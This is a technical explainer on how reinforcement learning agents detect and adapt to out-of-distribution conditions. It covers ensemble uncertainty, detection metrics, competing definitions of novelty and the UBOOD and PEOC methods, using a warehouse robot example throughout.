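# How agents detect unfamiliar tasks and adapt to them

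## What happens when a trained agent meets something new

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and learns over many repetitions to choose actions that earn more reward. Training covers a limited range of conditions, and agents often meet others once deployed. Researchers call a situation in-distribution if it resembles the agent's training experience, under some stated definition of similarity, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. OOD detection means recognising an unfamiliar situation while the agent is in it, and adaptation means making the agent competent there.

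A hypothetical delivery robot learns to carry parcels through a warehouse with dry floors, and its developers then freeze the neural network that controls it. Later, a cold store leaks and part of the floor turns to ice. The robot approaches a corner at its usual speed, the network outputs the usual braking command, and the robot slides into a rack. A week later, a smear of grease covers half the camera lens. The images now resemble nothing in the training data, yet the network still outputs a steering command for each one. Then, when the floor is dry and the lens is clean, the warehouse starts sending fragile parcels to a new counter, but the robot takes them all to the old one. The network never outputs anything that an operator could read as a warning.

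*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) lists mechanical wear, weather and the behaviour of other actors among the ordinary causes of such changes, so even an agent trained in the real environment can encounter them. The agent's own actions can also make matters worse. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that drives over a shelf because the shelf has moved. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent, and each later decision starts from a situation even further from those in training.

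### The agent in symbols

The standard model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). The state s is the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position, speed and cargo. The action a is what the agent does in that state. The transition function P(s′ | s, a), also called the dynamics of the environment, gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for that action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain all the information relevant to what happens next.

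In these terms, the robot's three mishaps are different kinds of change. Ice alters P, because the same braking command in the same state now leads to a different next state; this is a dynamics change. Grease alters only what the agent observes, not P, so it is a sensory change. The new delivery rule alters R, so it is a goal change. A detector built for one kind can miss the others entirely, and researchers disagree on which should count as OOD.

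A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Training searches for a policy with a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) + γ R(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² R(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the robot must take two steps with a reward of −1 each before the step that completes a delivery and earns a reward of 100, its return with γ = 0.9 is −1 − 0.9 + 81 = 79.1. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Many agents approximate Q with a neural network and take the action with the largest value.

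That last operation explains why the network gives no warning. If the robot can brake, turn left, turn right or drive on, the network outputs four numbers for an image of grease just as it does for a clean image, and one of them is always the largest (or ties for it). Training fitted those numbers to recorded experience. For inputs unlike that experience, the numbers are a by-product of fitting the network to other inputs, and the calculation never compares the input with the training data. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that learned policies can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations "without signalizing any uncertainty about the current inputs".

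Q, an agent's estimate of its future reward, may still be somewhat lower in unfamiliar states. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) placed agents with simulated bodies in states that other agents had reached. Q was lower in the states from which the agents went on to fail than in those from which they succeeded. But even where they succeeded, and performed almost as well as the other agents, Q was far lower than in their own familiar states. A low Q was therefore a poor guide to whether an agent was about to fail or was just in an unfamiliar state.

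### Uncertainty and ensembles

A more direct approach is to estimate how uncertain the network's output is, but the source of that uncertainty matters. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds, using the example of cars on a highway. If someone tries to predict how far each car travels in a given time without measuring speed, the distances will look random however many cars they observe. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment or from an unrecorded feature, and more data of the same sort cannot reduce it. If the person does measure speed, but every car so far has travelled at the same speed, their uncertainty about a faster car is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and observing cars at other speeds would reduce it.

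Epistemic uncertainty is useful for detecting unfamiliar tasks because it should be low where the agent has trained and high elsewhere. Its definition needs some care, though, because whether more data reduces it depends on which data is collected. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the usual source reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation obtained in a different way removes it entirely. Similarly, the robot would learn nothing about ice from another million hours on dry floors, but it might learn a good deal from one icy corner.

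The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is an ensemble. Developers train several networks with the same architecture on the same problem, but give each a different random starting point and often a different sample of the data. Where data are plentiful, the data force the networks towards similar answers. Where there are none, the networks are free to differ. For M networks f₁ to f_M, with mean prediction μ, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the disagreement as the average squared distance from that mean:

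u(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Suppose five networks predict the robot's stopping distance in metres. At a speed it has often driven, they predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, so u is 0.00004. At a speed it has never driven, they predict 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5, so u is 0.5, more than ten thousand times as large. An ensemble's networks can also predict Q, in which case their disagreement is about how good an action is.

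The formula has two weaknesses. First, it depends only on s and a. If the robot's sensors can't detect the ice, s looks the same as on a dry floor, and u stays low until the robot has already begun to slide. Second, the networks can agree on a wrong prediction. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, observes that members that have converged to highly correlated solutions give a narrow estimate even when their shared prediction is wrong. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested one family of five models that predict an environment's future. Their disagreement tracked the size of the prediction error fairly well in situations that a task-solving policy produces (a rank correlation of 0.678), but hardly at all in situations that random actions produce (0.027). Other ensembles may do better,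 but in this family the signal faded in the situations where a detector is most useful.

Researchers also dispute what disagreement measures. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possible explanations to two, each completely certain and contradicting the other. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty estimates for language-model agents, notes that epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum under one definition, because the candidates disagree as much as they can, but close to zero under another, because only two candidates remain. For detection, the practical question is whether the estimate rises in unfamiliar situations, which has to be tested.

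### Why developers build detectors from familiar data

A classifier trained on examples of dry and icy floors would detect ice, but there is no particular reason to expect it to respond to spilled oil. And if the robot's developers had thought of ice in time, they could have included it in the robot's own training. Müller and colleagues argue more generally that anomalous data are scarce, expensive and in most cases impossible to obtain, so nobody can expect an exhaustive set of them. They rule out ordinary supervised learning for this reason.

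This leaves one-class classification, in which developers model the familiar and treat a large departure from it as unfamiliar. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) follow the usual procedure in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They fit the detector on trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) that contain no anomaly, then use a separate batch of clean trajectories to decide how large a departure should raise an alarm. The second batch matters because a model tends to fit its training data unusually well, so a limit derived from those data would be too strict.

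With only clean data, a developer can estimate how often the detector will raise a false alarm, but not how often it will catch a real change. To estimate that, researchers have to create anomalies themselves, for example by adding sensor noise or jamming an actuator, and the result covers only the anomalies they thought of.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A detector gives each state, transition or sequence an anomaly score, which is higher for less familiar ones. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Here are ten invented examples from the robot's floor, in order of score, with the threshold at 0.40.

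| Example | Floor | Score | Alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ice | 0.90 | yes | true alarm |
| 2 | ice | 0.70 | yes | true alarm |
| 3 | dry | 0.60 | yes | false alarm |
| 4 | ice | 0.50 | yes | true alarm |
| 5 | dry | 0.35 | no | correct |
| 6 | ice | 0.30 | no | miss |
| 7 | dry | 0.20 | no | correct |
| 8 | dry | 0.15 | no | correct |
| 9 | dry | 0.10 | no | correct |
| 10 | dry | 0.05 | no | correct |

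The true alarm rate, or recall, is the share of icy examples that raise an alarm, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. The false alarm rate is the share of dry examples that raise an alarm, here 1 of 6, or about 0.17. Precision is the share of alarms that icy examples raise, here also 3 of 4. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.75.

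All of these depend on the threshold. At 0.25 the detector catches all four icy examples but raises a second false alarm, and F1 rises to 0.80. At 0.65 there are no false alarms, but the detector misses half the icy examples and F1 falls to 0.67. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and take the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers). The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar example scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the icy example scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.875.

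*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated moon landing. The average AUC ranged from 0.495 for the worst detector to 0.874 for the best, and ensemble disagreement came fourth with 0.720. The study used only one trained policy in one environment, so the ranking may not carry over to other tasks.

An alarm can have a good AUC and still be unusable. Suppose the robot takes 600 dry steps and 4 icy ones in a shift, with the rates in the table unchanged. It would produce 3 true alarms and 100 false ones. The AUC would still be 0.875, but F1 would drop to about 0.06.

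### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

An agent that does well in a changed environment has not necessarily detected the change. Haider and colleagues disturbed a simulated pole-balancing cart by changing its mass, its actions and the forces on it. Even severe disturbances reduced the policy's reward by only 2% on average. The policy generalised, meaning that it kept working without detecting that the physics had changed. A separate detector identified the disturbed steps on the same cart with an AUC of 0.96. Detection improves safety only if it leads to a response, and Haider and colleagues state that their method does not address how to react.

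Responding safely is a separate ability, and it does not strictly require detection. A warehouse could limit the robot to walking pace at all times, which would make most slides harmless even if the ice went undetected. Adapting means recovering performance under the new conditions, for instance by braking earlier after two or three slides. A controller that constantly corrects its braking from recent experience can adapt without ever raising an alarm, but it may do some damage while it learns.

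Evaluations do not always separate these abilities. In a military simulation, *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives an agent full marks if it destroys the target without friendly casualties, and half marks if it avoids casualties but fails to destroy the target. The paper takes half marks to mean that the agent detected the novelty and understood it well enough to abort, and full marks to mean that it successfully detected and characterised the novelty. Neither inference is safe, because an agent that generalised well would earn full marks without detecting anything, and an over-cautious one could earn half marks by habit. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) separates the abilities better in its evaluation of an agent that plays Monopoly. It counts the trials in which the agent detected a rule change without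 an earlier false alarm, and separately compares the agent's win ratio after the change with a baseline agent's win ratio before it.

An agent's ability to generalise may even compete with its ability to detect new conditions, because developers often improve generalisation by training the agent to ignore whatever is irrelevant to its task. Müller and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that ignores the signs of a forest fire because its only goal is to reach the other end of the highway. They leave open whether better generalisation makes detection worse, but they would like an agent to act sensibly under new conditions and still report them as new.

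Developers first have to decide which changes matter, since a detector for ice and a detector for a new delivery rule need different inputs. They can then build the detector, set its threshold from familiar data, and test whether its alarms come early enough to prevent harm. They need to know how often the alarm is wrong, and how late it comes, before they can sensibly choose whether it should stop the robot or hand control to a simpler controller or a human. Adaptation comes last because the robot has to stay safe while it works out what has changed. Adapting takes less computation if the network's weights stay fixed and the robot draws on recent experience. If that is not enough, the network can be trained further during deployment.

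## Deciding which changes the agent should notice

A rough test of whether an input is unfamiliar to an image classifier is whether it belongs to any of the classifier's classes. A photograph of a lorry fails this test if the classifier sorts cats from dogs, and every answer the classifier can give is wrong. An agent has no such list of classes. Haider and colleagues (2023) point out that many policies can be equally good, so a given input has no single correct action. The warehouse robot can pass a pillar on either side and earn the same return. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) adds that the sequence of earlier inputs can matter as well as the current one.

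Researchers have therefore had to define "unlike training", and their definitions differ. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus among earlier studies. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) still found inconsistent definitions. The choice of definition determines which failures a detector's developers will test for.

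### The competing definitions

Sedlmeier and colleagues define familiarity by the agent's experience. Every state-action pair (s, a) that the agent used in training is in-distribution, and every other pair is OOD. Taken literally, this makes almost everything OOD when quantities are continuous, since a robot that trained at about 1.5 metres per second has probably never driven at exactly 1.4837. In practice their detector relies on an approximate relation between epistemic uncertainty σ and the density p of the training data:

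σ(s, a) ∝ 1 / p(s, a)

A new state-action pair (s, a) in a well-covered region gets a low score. But the definition of in-distribution doesn't include the next state, so the pair remains in-distribution even when there is ice that the sensors can't detect.

Haider and colleagues (2023) look for a change in the world instead. They count samples from a perturbed version of the training MDP as OOD if the perturbation shifts the transition function. A heavier body part or an outside force qualifies. Scaling the agent's actions before they reach the environment does too, because the same intended action then has a different result. Sensor noise and a rarely visited aisle don't qualify, because neither changes how the environment responds to actions.

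Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, include sensor faults among the changes an agent should detect. They adapt a scheme for classifiers, in which a sensory shift changes the distribution of inputs and a semantic shift changes the distribution of labels. RL has no labels, so they use the transition function instead. A sensory anomaly is then a change in what the agent senses, and a semantic anomaly is a change in the environment's dynamics. "Generalised OOD detection" means detecting either. The word "semantic" is a little misleading, because it covers changes that have nothing to do with meaning, such as a change in gravity. Their example of a sensory anomaly is a smudge on a robot's lens, which causes systematic errors instead of random misreadings. A smudge can also make the environment partially observable,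 so that the agent's input no longer determines its state.

Neither of these definitions covers a state that was always possible but that the agent rarely reached. Prashant and colleagues include it by dividing OOD execution into two kinds. State-based OOD execution occurs when the agent reaches a state it met too rarely in training, and environment-based OOD execution occurs when the transition function differs from the one in training. They argue that existing detectors each handle only one kind. Uncertainty about value reflects the training environment, so it can stay low in a familiar state even when the transition function has changed. A dynamics detector, they claim, cannot identify unfamiliar states.

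That last claim is probably too strong. A learned dynamics model also tends to predict less accurately where it had little data, and Haider and colleagues (2023) noticed slightly larger errors in the short opening phase of some tasks, which makes up little of the data. But the two signals do carry different information. If the agent's value estimate is uncertain but the current transition is ordinary, Prashant and colleagues treat the transition as in-distribution and the uncertainty as a sign of trouble later, because uncertainty about later states affects the value estimates of earlier ones.

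Prashant and colleagues' formal condition also covers some situations that the agent knows well. A transition is OOD if the next state is too likely to differ from the average next state in training. Suppose the robot brakes on a damp ramp and stops after 0.4 metres half the time and after 0.8 metres the other half. The average is 0.6 metres, which never occurs, so every stop on the ramp would count as OOD however often the robot had practised there. They intend this, since they want an alarm wherever outcomes are highly uncertain, but it means that "OOD" covers unpredictable situations as well as unfamiliar ones.

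The taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues is the broadest of these. They factor the probability of a single step, in which the agent is in state s, receives observation o, takes action a, moves to state s′ and earns reward r:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

The factors that can change are, in order, the starting state, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy, the dynamics and the reward. The implementation might change when developers compress the robot's network to run on a cheaper chip, so that the same policy produces slightly different actions. The taxonomy also classifies changes by when they happen, because a difference between training and deployment requires different tests from a change that happens halfway through a work shift.

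In this scheme, a shift occurs only when one of the five mechanisms changes. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. Every state differs from the last, but there is no shift until the rule changes, for example to two cells per step. For the same reason, they do not count gaps in the agent's experience of an unchanged world as shifts. The taxonomy therefore covers the new delivery rule, which the other definitions do not, but leaves out the rare state that Prashant and colleagues had added.

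### How similar is similar enough?

All these definitions still need a standard for how similar something must be to the agent's past experience to count as familiar. The strictest standard that Haider and colleagues (2024) discuss treats any state, transition or whole episode the agent did not directly encounter as unknown. Any looser standard depends on a measure of similarity, and they describe seven candidates.

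The simplest method compares single states by the distance between their coordinates. Without rescaling, a difference of 5 kilograms would outweigh a difference of 0.5 metres per second, so *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models of the environment, rescales each coordinate by its spread in the training data. For each of 200 test episodes, it then averages the distance from the states on an expert's path to their 50 nearest neighbours among 50,000 training states. It labels the half of the episodes with the larger averages OOD. On one task, the paper's own planner scored 87% on the familiar half and 61% on the OOD half, so the label did track difficulty. But a split at the median labels half the episodes OOD even when all of them are close to the training data, and only half when none are.

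We can compare trajectories by adding up the distances between them at each step. This takes time into account, but it can be a poor measure of how similar the behaviour is. If the robot's training run visits positions 0, 1, 2, 3, a run through 2, 3, 4, 5 has the same shape but a total distance of 8. A run through 0, 2, 1, 3 reverses direction partway, but it counts as more similar because its total distance is only 2.

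A third option is to compare the processes that generate the data. For a simple process, developers can fit a probability distribution and check how likely new observations are under it. Most environments are too complicated for that, so Haider and colleagues suggest using a dynamics model instead and measuring dissimilarity by the error between its predicted next state and the actual one. A fourth, closely related option is to represent the properties that vary, such as friction, with a context variable c. Each value of c gives a different MDP, but the underlying process is recognisably the same. Müller and colleagues frame anomaly detection this way, as deciding whether the agent is in a familiar or unfamiliar context. The agent usually cannot observe c and has to infer it from what happens.

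The fifth notion, semantic similarity, concerns meaning. Two images of a pallet may differ in most of their pixels and still show the same kind of object. Haider and colleagues know of no universal way to measure this. Their sixth notion treats two states as similar if their expected future rewards are similar. However, the reward is usually unavailable during deployment, and states with equal value can still be very different. A robot that has finished its shift and one that has been disabled by a fall might both have an expected future reward of zero.

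Finally, similarity can refer to the task. A robot arm that throws boxes encounters very different states from one that picks them up, even in the same room with the same boxes. Haider and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, but they conclude that a detector built on one notion of similarity can catch only certain kinds of anomaly. In their pick-and-place experiment, the nearest-neighbour detector did best on boxes in extreme positions, and the dynamics detector did best on boxes of unusual weight.

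### Where unfamiliar situations come from

The same paper gives three reasons why something may be unknown to an agent. The environment may have changed since training, as when the cold store leaks. The agent may have explored too little, so that part of an unchanged warehouse is new to it. Or it may have learned too little from what it did encounter, because training was too short, the network was too small, or later training overwrote what it had learned earlier.

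Any definition of unfamiliarity based on visits can miss insufficient learning. The robot may have crossed a busy junction ten thousand times and still handle it badly, but a record of visited states would class the junction as familiar.

Haider and colleagues call insufficient exploration and insufficient learning "known unknowns", since developers could in principle discover both in the training environment. They might then fix the problem before deployment with more exploration or a larger network. Haider and colleagues' experiments focus on a third cause, a change in the environment after training, which they call an "unknown unknown". All three can affect a deployed robot, and an alarm doesn't necessarily show which one triggered it.

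### Four cases

Four changes in the warehouse illustrate the differences. Noise corrupts the camera image. The robot carries a load far heavier than any in training and has no scale to weigh it. The robot enters a steep aisle that was always there but that it never used in training. The fragile parcels now go to a new counter, with no change to the robot's inputs. The table shows whether each change counts as OOD.

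| Definition | Sensor noise | Heavier load | Rare state, unchanged world | New goal, same dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvisited state-action pair (Sedlmeier and colleagues) | if the corrupted readings are new | only once it leads to new states | yes | no |
| Shifted transition function (Haider and colleagues, 2023) | no | yes, if severe | no | no |
| Sensory or semantic anomaly (Nasvytis and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | no |
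| State-based or environment-based (Prashant and colleagues) | if transitions look different | yes | yes | no, by assumption |
| Changed component (Wibowo and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | yes |

A detector may respond to changes that its designers' definition leaves out. Haider and colleagues (2023) exclude sensor noise from their definition, but their dynamics detector still picked up random noise with an AUC of at least 0.99 in all seven environments. The noise made readings differ from the model's predictions, as a change in the physics would. Slow sensor drift was harder to detect, with AUCs from 0.57 to 1.00.

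The observations may also be too ambiguous to reveal a change. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera has become mirrored, so the right side now looks like the left. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time. Two mechanisms have changed, but the agent can't tell until it moves and the image shifts the wrong way. Working out from data which mechanism has changed remains an open problem, which Wibowo and colleagues leave to future work.

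The new goal is harder still, and for a detector that monitors only dynamics it is impossible. Such a detector computes its score from s, a and s′. The probability of a particular triple is

d(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

where d(s) is the share of time the robot spends in state s. The policy π is fixed and the dynamics P are unchanged. Together with the starting states, which are also unchanged, they determine d. The reward R appears nowhere. The scores therefore have exactly the same distribution before and after the new delivery rule, and the AUC is 0.5 however accurate the dynamics model is. The argument applies equally to a detector that measures distances between states, or to one that measures the uncertainty of a frozen Q network.

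A detector can detect a goal change only if some of its input depends on the goal. For example, the parcel might carry a new kind of label, which makes the observation itself unfamiliar, or a customer might complain. Müller and colleagues note that if the reward is available during deployment, comparing its statistics with those from training works well. They set this case aside because computing the reward in the real world may require human supervision or expensive monitoring. Prashant and colleagues exclude goal changes by assuming that the reward attached to each state stays the same.

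### Should a detector report harmless changes?

On the strictest view, any situation the agent didn't encounter in training is unknown, even if the only change is a new wheel that makes the robot 1% heavier and every parcel still arrives on time. Haider and colleagues (2024) see the appeal of this view for safety, because if the agent acts only in situations it encountered in training, its behaviour there is already known and developers can make strict guarantees. But the agent then can't generalise beyond its training data at all, so a robot would hardly move because it would have to stop at every unrecorded combination of speed, position and load.

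Haider and colleagues (2023), by contrast, expect a detector to raise an alarm when a perturbation is severe enough to hurt the policy's performance, but not when it is minor and the policy works as before. Their minor perturbations changed masses and actions by 1% and applied weak forces. Under these changes, the policies lost at most 1% of their reward on average, and no detector averaged an AUC above 0.60 on any of the four tasks. Haider and colleagues consider these misses tolerable because such changes matter less for the agent's reliability.

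Haider and colleagues' own results show a weakness in this position. On the pole-balancing cart, even the severe perturbations barely affected performance, yet the researchers count detecting them as a success. They are thus using two criteria, the size of the change and its effect on reward, which don't always agree. They concede that an MDP could in theory change drastically without affecting the reward at all, but they leave such cases out.

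Those cases matter because a reward measures only what its designers thought to include. The robot might deliver every parcel on time while an overloaded axle wears out. Müller and colleagues warn that designers of complicated systems can rarely write down a fully suitable objective, so information irrelevant to the stated objective may still matter for safety. Nasvytis and colleagues add that disturbances too slight to matter at any one step can do significant damage over a long period.

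Too many alarms also cause problems. Müller and colleagues mention alert fatigue, in which operators stop paying attention, and the disruption of repeatedly switching policies. They also call it a misconception that all anomalies are dangerous. Haider and colleagues (2024) agree that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and describe OOD detection as overly sensitive and not very specific to real threats.

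Much of the disagreement disappears if developers separate recording a change from acting on it. The agent can note a slight increase in the robot's weight in a maintenance log, but it has to slow the robot at once on ice. This fits Müller and colleagues' preference for agents that cope with new conditions and still report them. Developers still need to limit what the agent records, because operators will ignore an overfull log as readily as a constant alarm. The agent also couldn't meet a requirement to report every 1% change if the available detectors do little better than chance on changes of that size.

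### Writing down what the detector must catch

Haider and colleagues (2024) recommend that developers start with the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and then consider what signs unknown events could produce before designing a detector. These steps and the components that Wibowo and colleagues list together form a short procedure.

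1. Describe the normal operating conditions with numbers. The robot might work on dry concrete, with loads of up to 20 kilograms and at least a stated level of light.
2. Go through the starting states, observations, policy implementation, dynamics and reward, and write down how each could depart from those conditions, either before deployment or during it. Add rare states and poorly learned ones separately, because neither requires the world to change.
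3. Set a tolerance for each departure. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) does this with a maximum KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. For the robot, a stopping distance more than 10% above normal may be easier to check.
4. Name the signal that would reveal each departure. Ice changes the relation between braking and stopping distance, so the detector needs actions and next states. A new delivery rule may leave no trace in either, so the warehouse has to send it to the robot as an instruction.
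5. Decide which departures go into a log and which require an immediate response, and name the harm that the response should prevent.
6. List what the detector will not cover, and limit any claim about it to the changes that the developers have tested. Wibowo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms in a simple grid world and found that their ranking depended on which component had changed.

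## Detecting novelty from the agent's own uncertainty

The easiest way to detect novelty is to use the network that already controls the agent, because developers then don't need a second model of the environment. A single Q-value reveals little about novelty, since the network produces one for every input, familiar or not. Two methods from 2020 measure the agent's uncertainty instead. UBOOD compares several estimates of Q for the same action, and PEOC measures how random the policy's choice of action is. Neither uses the state that follows the action, so both can respond to a change only once it affects what the agent observes.

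### Ten value estimates from one network

Sedlmeier and colleagues designed UBOOD (uncertainty-based out-of-distribution classification) for agents that learn a Q-function. It relies on epistemic uncertainty being low where training data are dense. They take this premise from 1990s research on regression, in which a network learns fixed target values. An RL agent's targets are less stable because it learns Q partly from its own earlier estimates, so the premise needed testing again.

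Training ten separate networks would take a lot of computation, so UBOOD uses a bootstrap network, in which two shared hidden layers of 64 neurons each lead to ten output heads. Each head estimates the Q-value of each action. A random mask determines which heads learn from each training example. In one version, each head has a 70% chance of learning from any given example. In another, all the heads learn from every example and differ only in their random starting weights.

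During deployment, the detector works as follows.

1. The agent observes state s and chooses action a.
2. Each of the K heads gives its own estimate Qₖ(s, a).
3. The detector takes the variance of these estimates as the anomaly score U(s, a). This is the disagreement formula for ensembles, applied to Q.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold c, the detector classifies the pair as OOD.

Suppose the warehouse robot has five heads. Their Q-value estimates for braking on a clean stretch of floor are 50, 51, 49, 50 and 50. The mean is 50, the squared deviations add up to 2, and the variance is 2/5 = 0.4. When grease covers the lens, their estimates for braking are 50, 62, 38, 55 and 45. The mean is still 50, so an operator who saw only the average Q-value would notice no difference, but the squared deviations now add up to 338 and the variance is 338/5 = 67.6.

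The threshold is the mean score of the training data plus one standard deviation:

c = mean(U) + sd(U)

If five training pairs score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.6, the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.51, and c is about 1.11. The greasy image triggers an alarm and the clean one doesn't, but the training pair that scored 1.6 would also trigger one. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of the training data would lie above c, and a robot that makes ten decisions a second would raise one or two false alarms a second. Sedlmeier and colleagues present the rule as a first workable solution and expect that better ones can replace it. Its advantage is that it needs no OOD examples and adjusts as training changes the scores.

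### Random priors and dropout

Bootstrap heads can agree in an unfamiliar state because they share most of their network. A second version of UBOOD therefore adds a random prior to the heads' outputs. The prior is the output of a separate network whose random weights never change. If the prior contributes 7 to a familiar state-action pair whose correct value is 50, training teaches each head to output about 43. In an unfamiliar state, no data have taught the heads what to add, so their outputs can differ widely. Without a prior, the heads' starting weights have to provide both this variety and a good starting point for learning.

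The third version uses dropout instead of separate heads. Dropout temporarily switches off a random selection of neurons. If the network processes the same input 40 or 80 times, with different neurons switched off each time, the variance of the outputs can serve as the score. With ordinary dropout, developers choose how often neurons switch off. An RL agent's data change during training, which would make this rate hard to tune by hand, so Sedlmeier and colleagues used concrete dropout, which learns a rate for each layer.

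### How well UBOOD separated familiar from unfamiliar

No suitable public environments existed at the time, so Sedlmeier and colleagues built two in which they could gradually increase the difference from training. The first is a gridworld, 12 cells wide and 4 high, in which a wall with two openings separates two rooms. During training, the agent starts in the five leftmost columns and must reach a goal in the five rightmost. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Each successive configuration shifts the starting range one column to the right and the goal range one column to the left.

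The second environment is a version of LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, in which the landing pad can move. The agent trains with the pad in the upper left and then faces pads progressively further to the lower right. In both environments, the agents trained only on the original configuration, for 10,000 episodes. The researchers then labelled all samples from that configuration familiar and all those from a changed one OOD. These are the F1 scores over the first five changed configurations.

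| Uncertainty estimate | Gridworld | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap heads, with or without a random prior | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The bootstrap versions generally scored higher as the environment moved further from training. In the gridworld, the lowest score was 0.674, on the first changed configuration, and the highest was 0.958, on the fifth. On LunarLander, a version with a random prior did best. Higher uncertainty was also associated with lower returns, so uncertainty gave some indication of performance. Dropout showed neither pattern. In the gridworld, its uncertainty fell sharply between the second and third changed configurations, even though the agent's return also fell.

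If there are equally many familiar and OOD samples, the low end of the bootstrap range, an F1 of 0.674, is barely better than the 0.667 a detector would get by always raising an alarm (precision 0.5, recall 1). The labels partly explain this low score. In the first changed gridworld, four of the five possible goal columns also occur in training, so the agent may already know many of the states labelled OOD. By the fifth configuration, none of the goal columns occur in training. Some of the rise in F1 therefore comes from cleaner labels, and we can't tell from these figures how much comes from greater sensitivity to larger changes.

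The tests also covered only one kind of change, in the positions of the goal and the landing pad. These positions are part of the agent's input, so every unfamiliar situation was visible in the observation. Sedlmeier and colleagues didn't alter gravity, jam an engine or add sensor noise, and they used only deterministic environments, in which an action in a given state always has the same result. When outcomes are random, it takes more data for the heads' outputs to converge, and a familiar but unpredictable state could get a higher uncertainty score than a new but predictable one.

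### Why dropout did worse

There was some earlier evidence of this failure. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already compared the same kinds of estimate in a gridworld whose start and goal sides they swapped after training. The bootstrap networks' uncertainty fell in the familiar world as training progressed and was higher in the mirrored world throughout. The dropout networks' uncertainty sometimes rose in the familiar world. At some stages of training, it was even lower in the mirrored world than in the familiar one, which would make any threshold useless.

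To explain why ordinary dropout's estimates were unreliable, Sedlmeier and colleagues cite Osband and colleagues, who developed the random prior. The spread of a dropout network's outputs doesn't necessarily shrink as data accumulate, because its neurons keep switching off at the same rate. Concrete dropout learns its rates from the data, which should have solved this problem, but its estimates were no more reliable.

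To explain dropout's weaker results, Sedlmeier and colleagues cite in the UBOOD paper a study of image classifiers by Beluch and colleagues (2018), in which ensembles also outperformed dropout. Beluch and colleagues suggested that two effects may combine to hurt dropout. Switching off neurons reduces the network's capacity, and the resulting predictions are less diverse than an ensemble's. This would fit the gridworld results, in which the gap between scores for familiar and unfamiliar states grew during training for the bootstrap network but not for the dropout network. But Sedlmeier and colleagues took the explanation from another field and did not test it separately. They also used small networks in two simple environments, so their results give good reason to prefer bootstrap heads but don't prove that dropout can never work in RL.

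### Measuring how random the policy is

Many agents don't choose actions by comparing Q-values. Policy-gradient methods train a network to output a probability for each action directly, and actor-critic methods combine such a policy with a learned estimate of value. For these agents, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, proposed PEOC, which uses the entropy of the action probabilities as the anomaly score:

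H(π(s)) = −Σᵢ π(aᵢ | s) log π(aᵢ | s)

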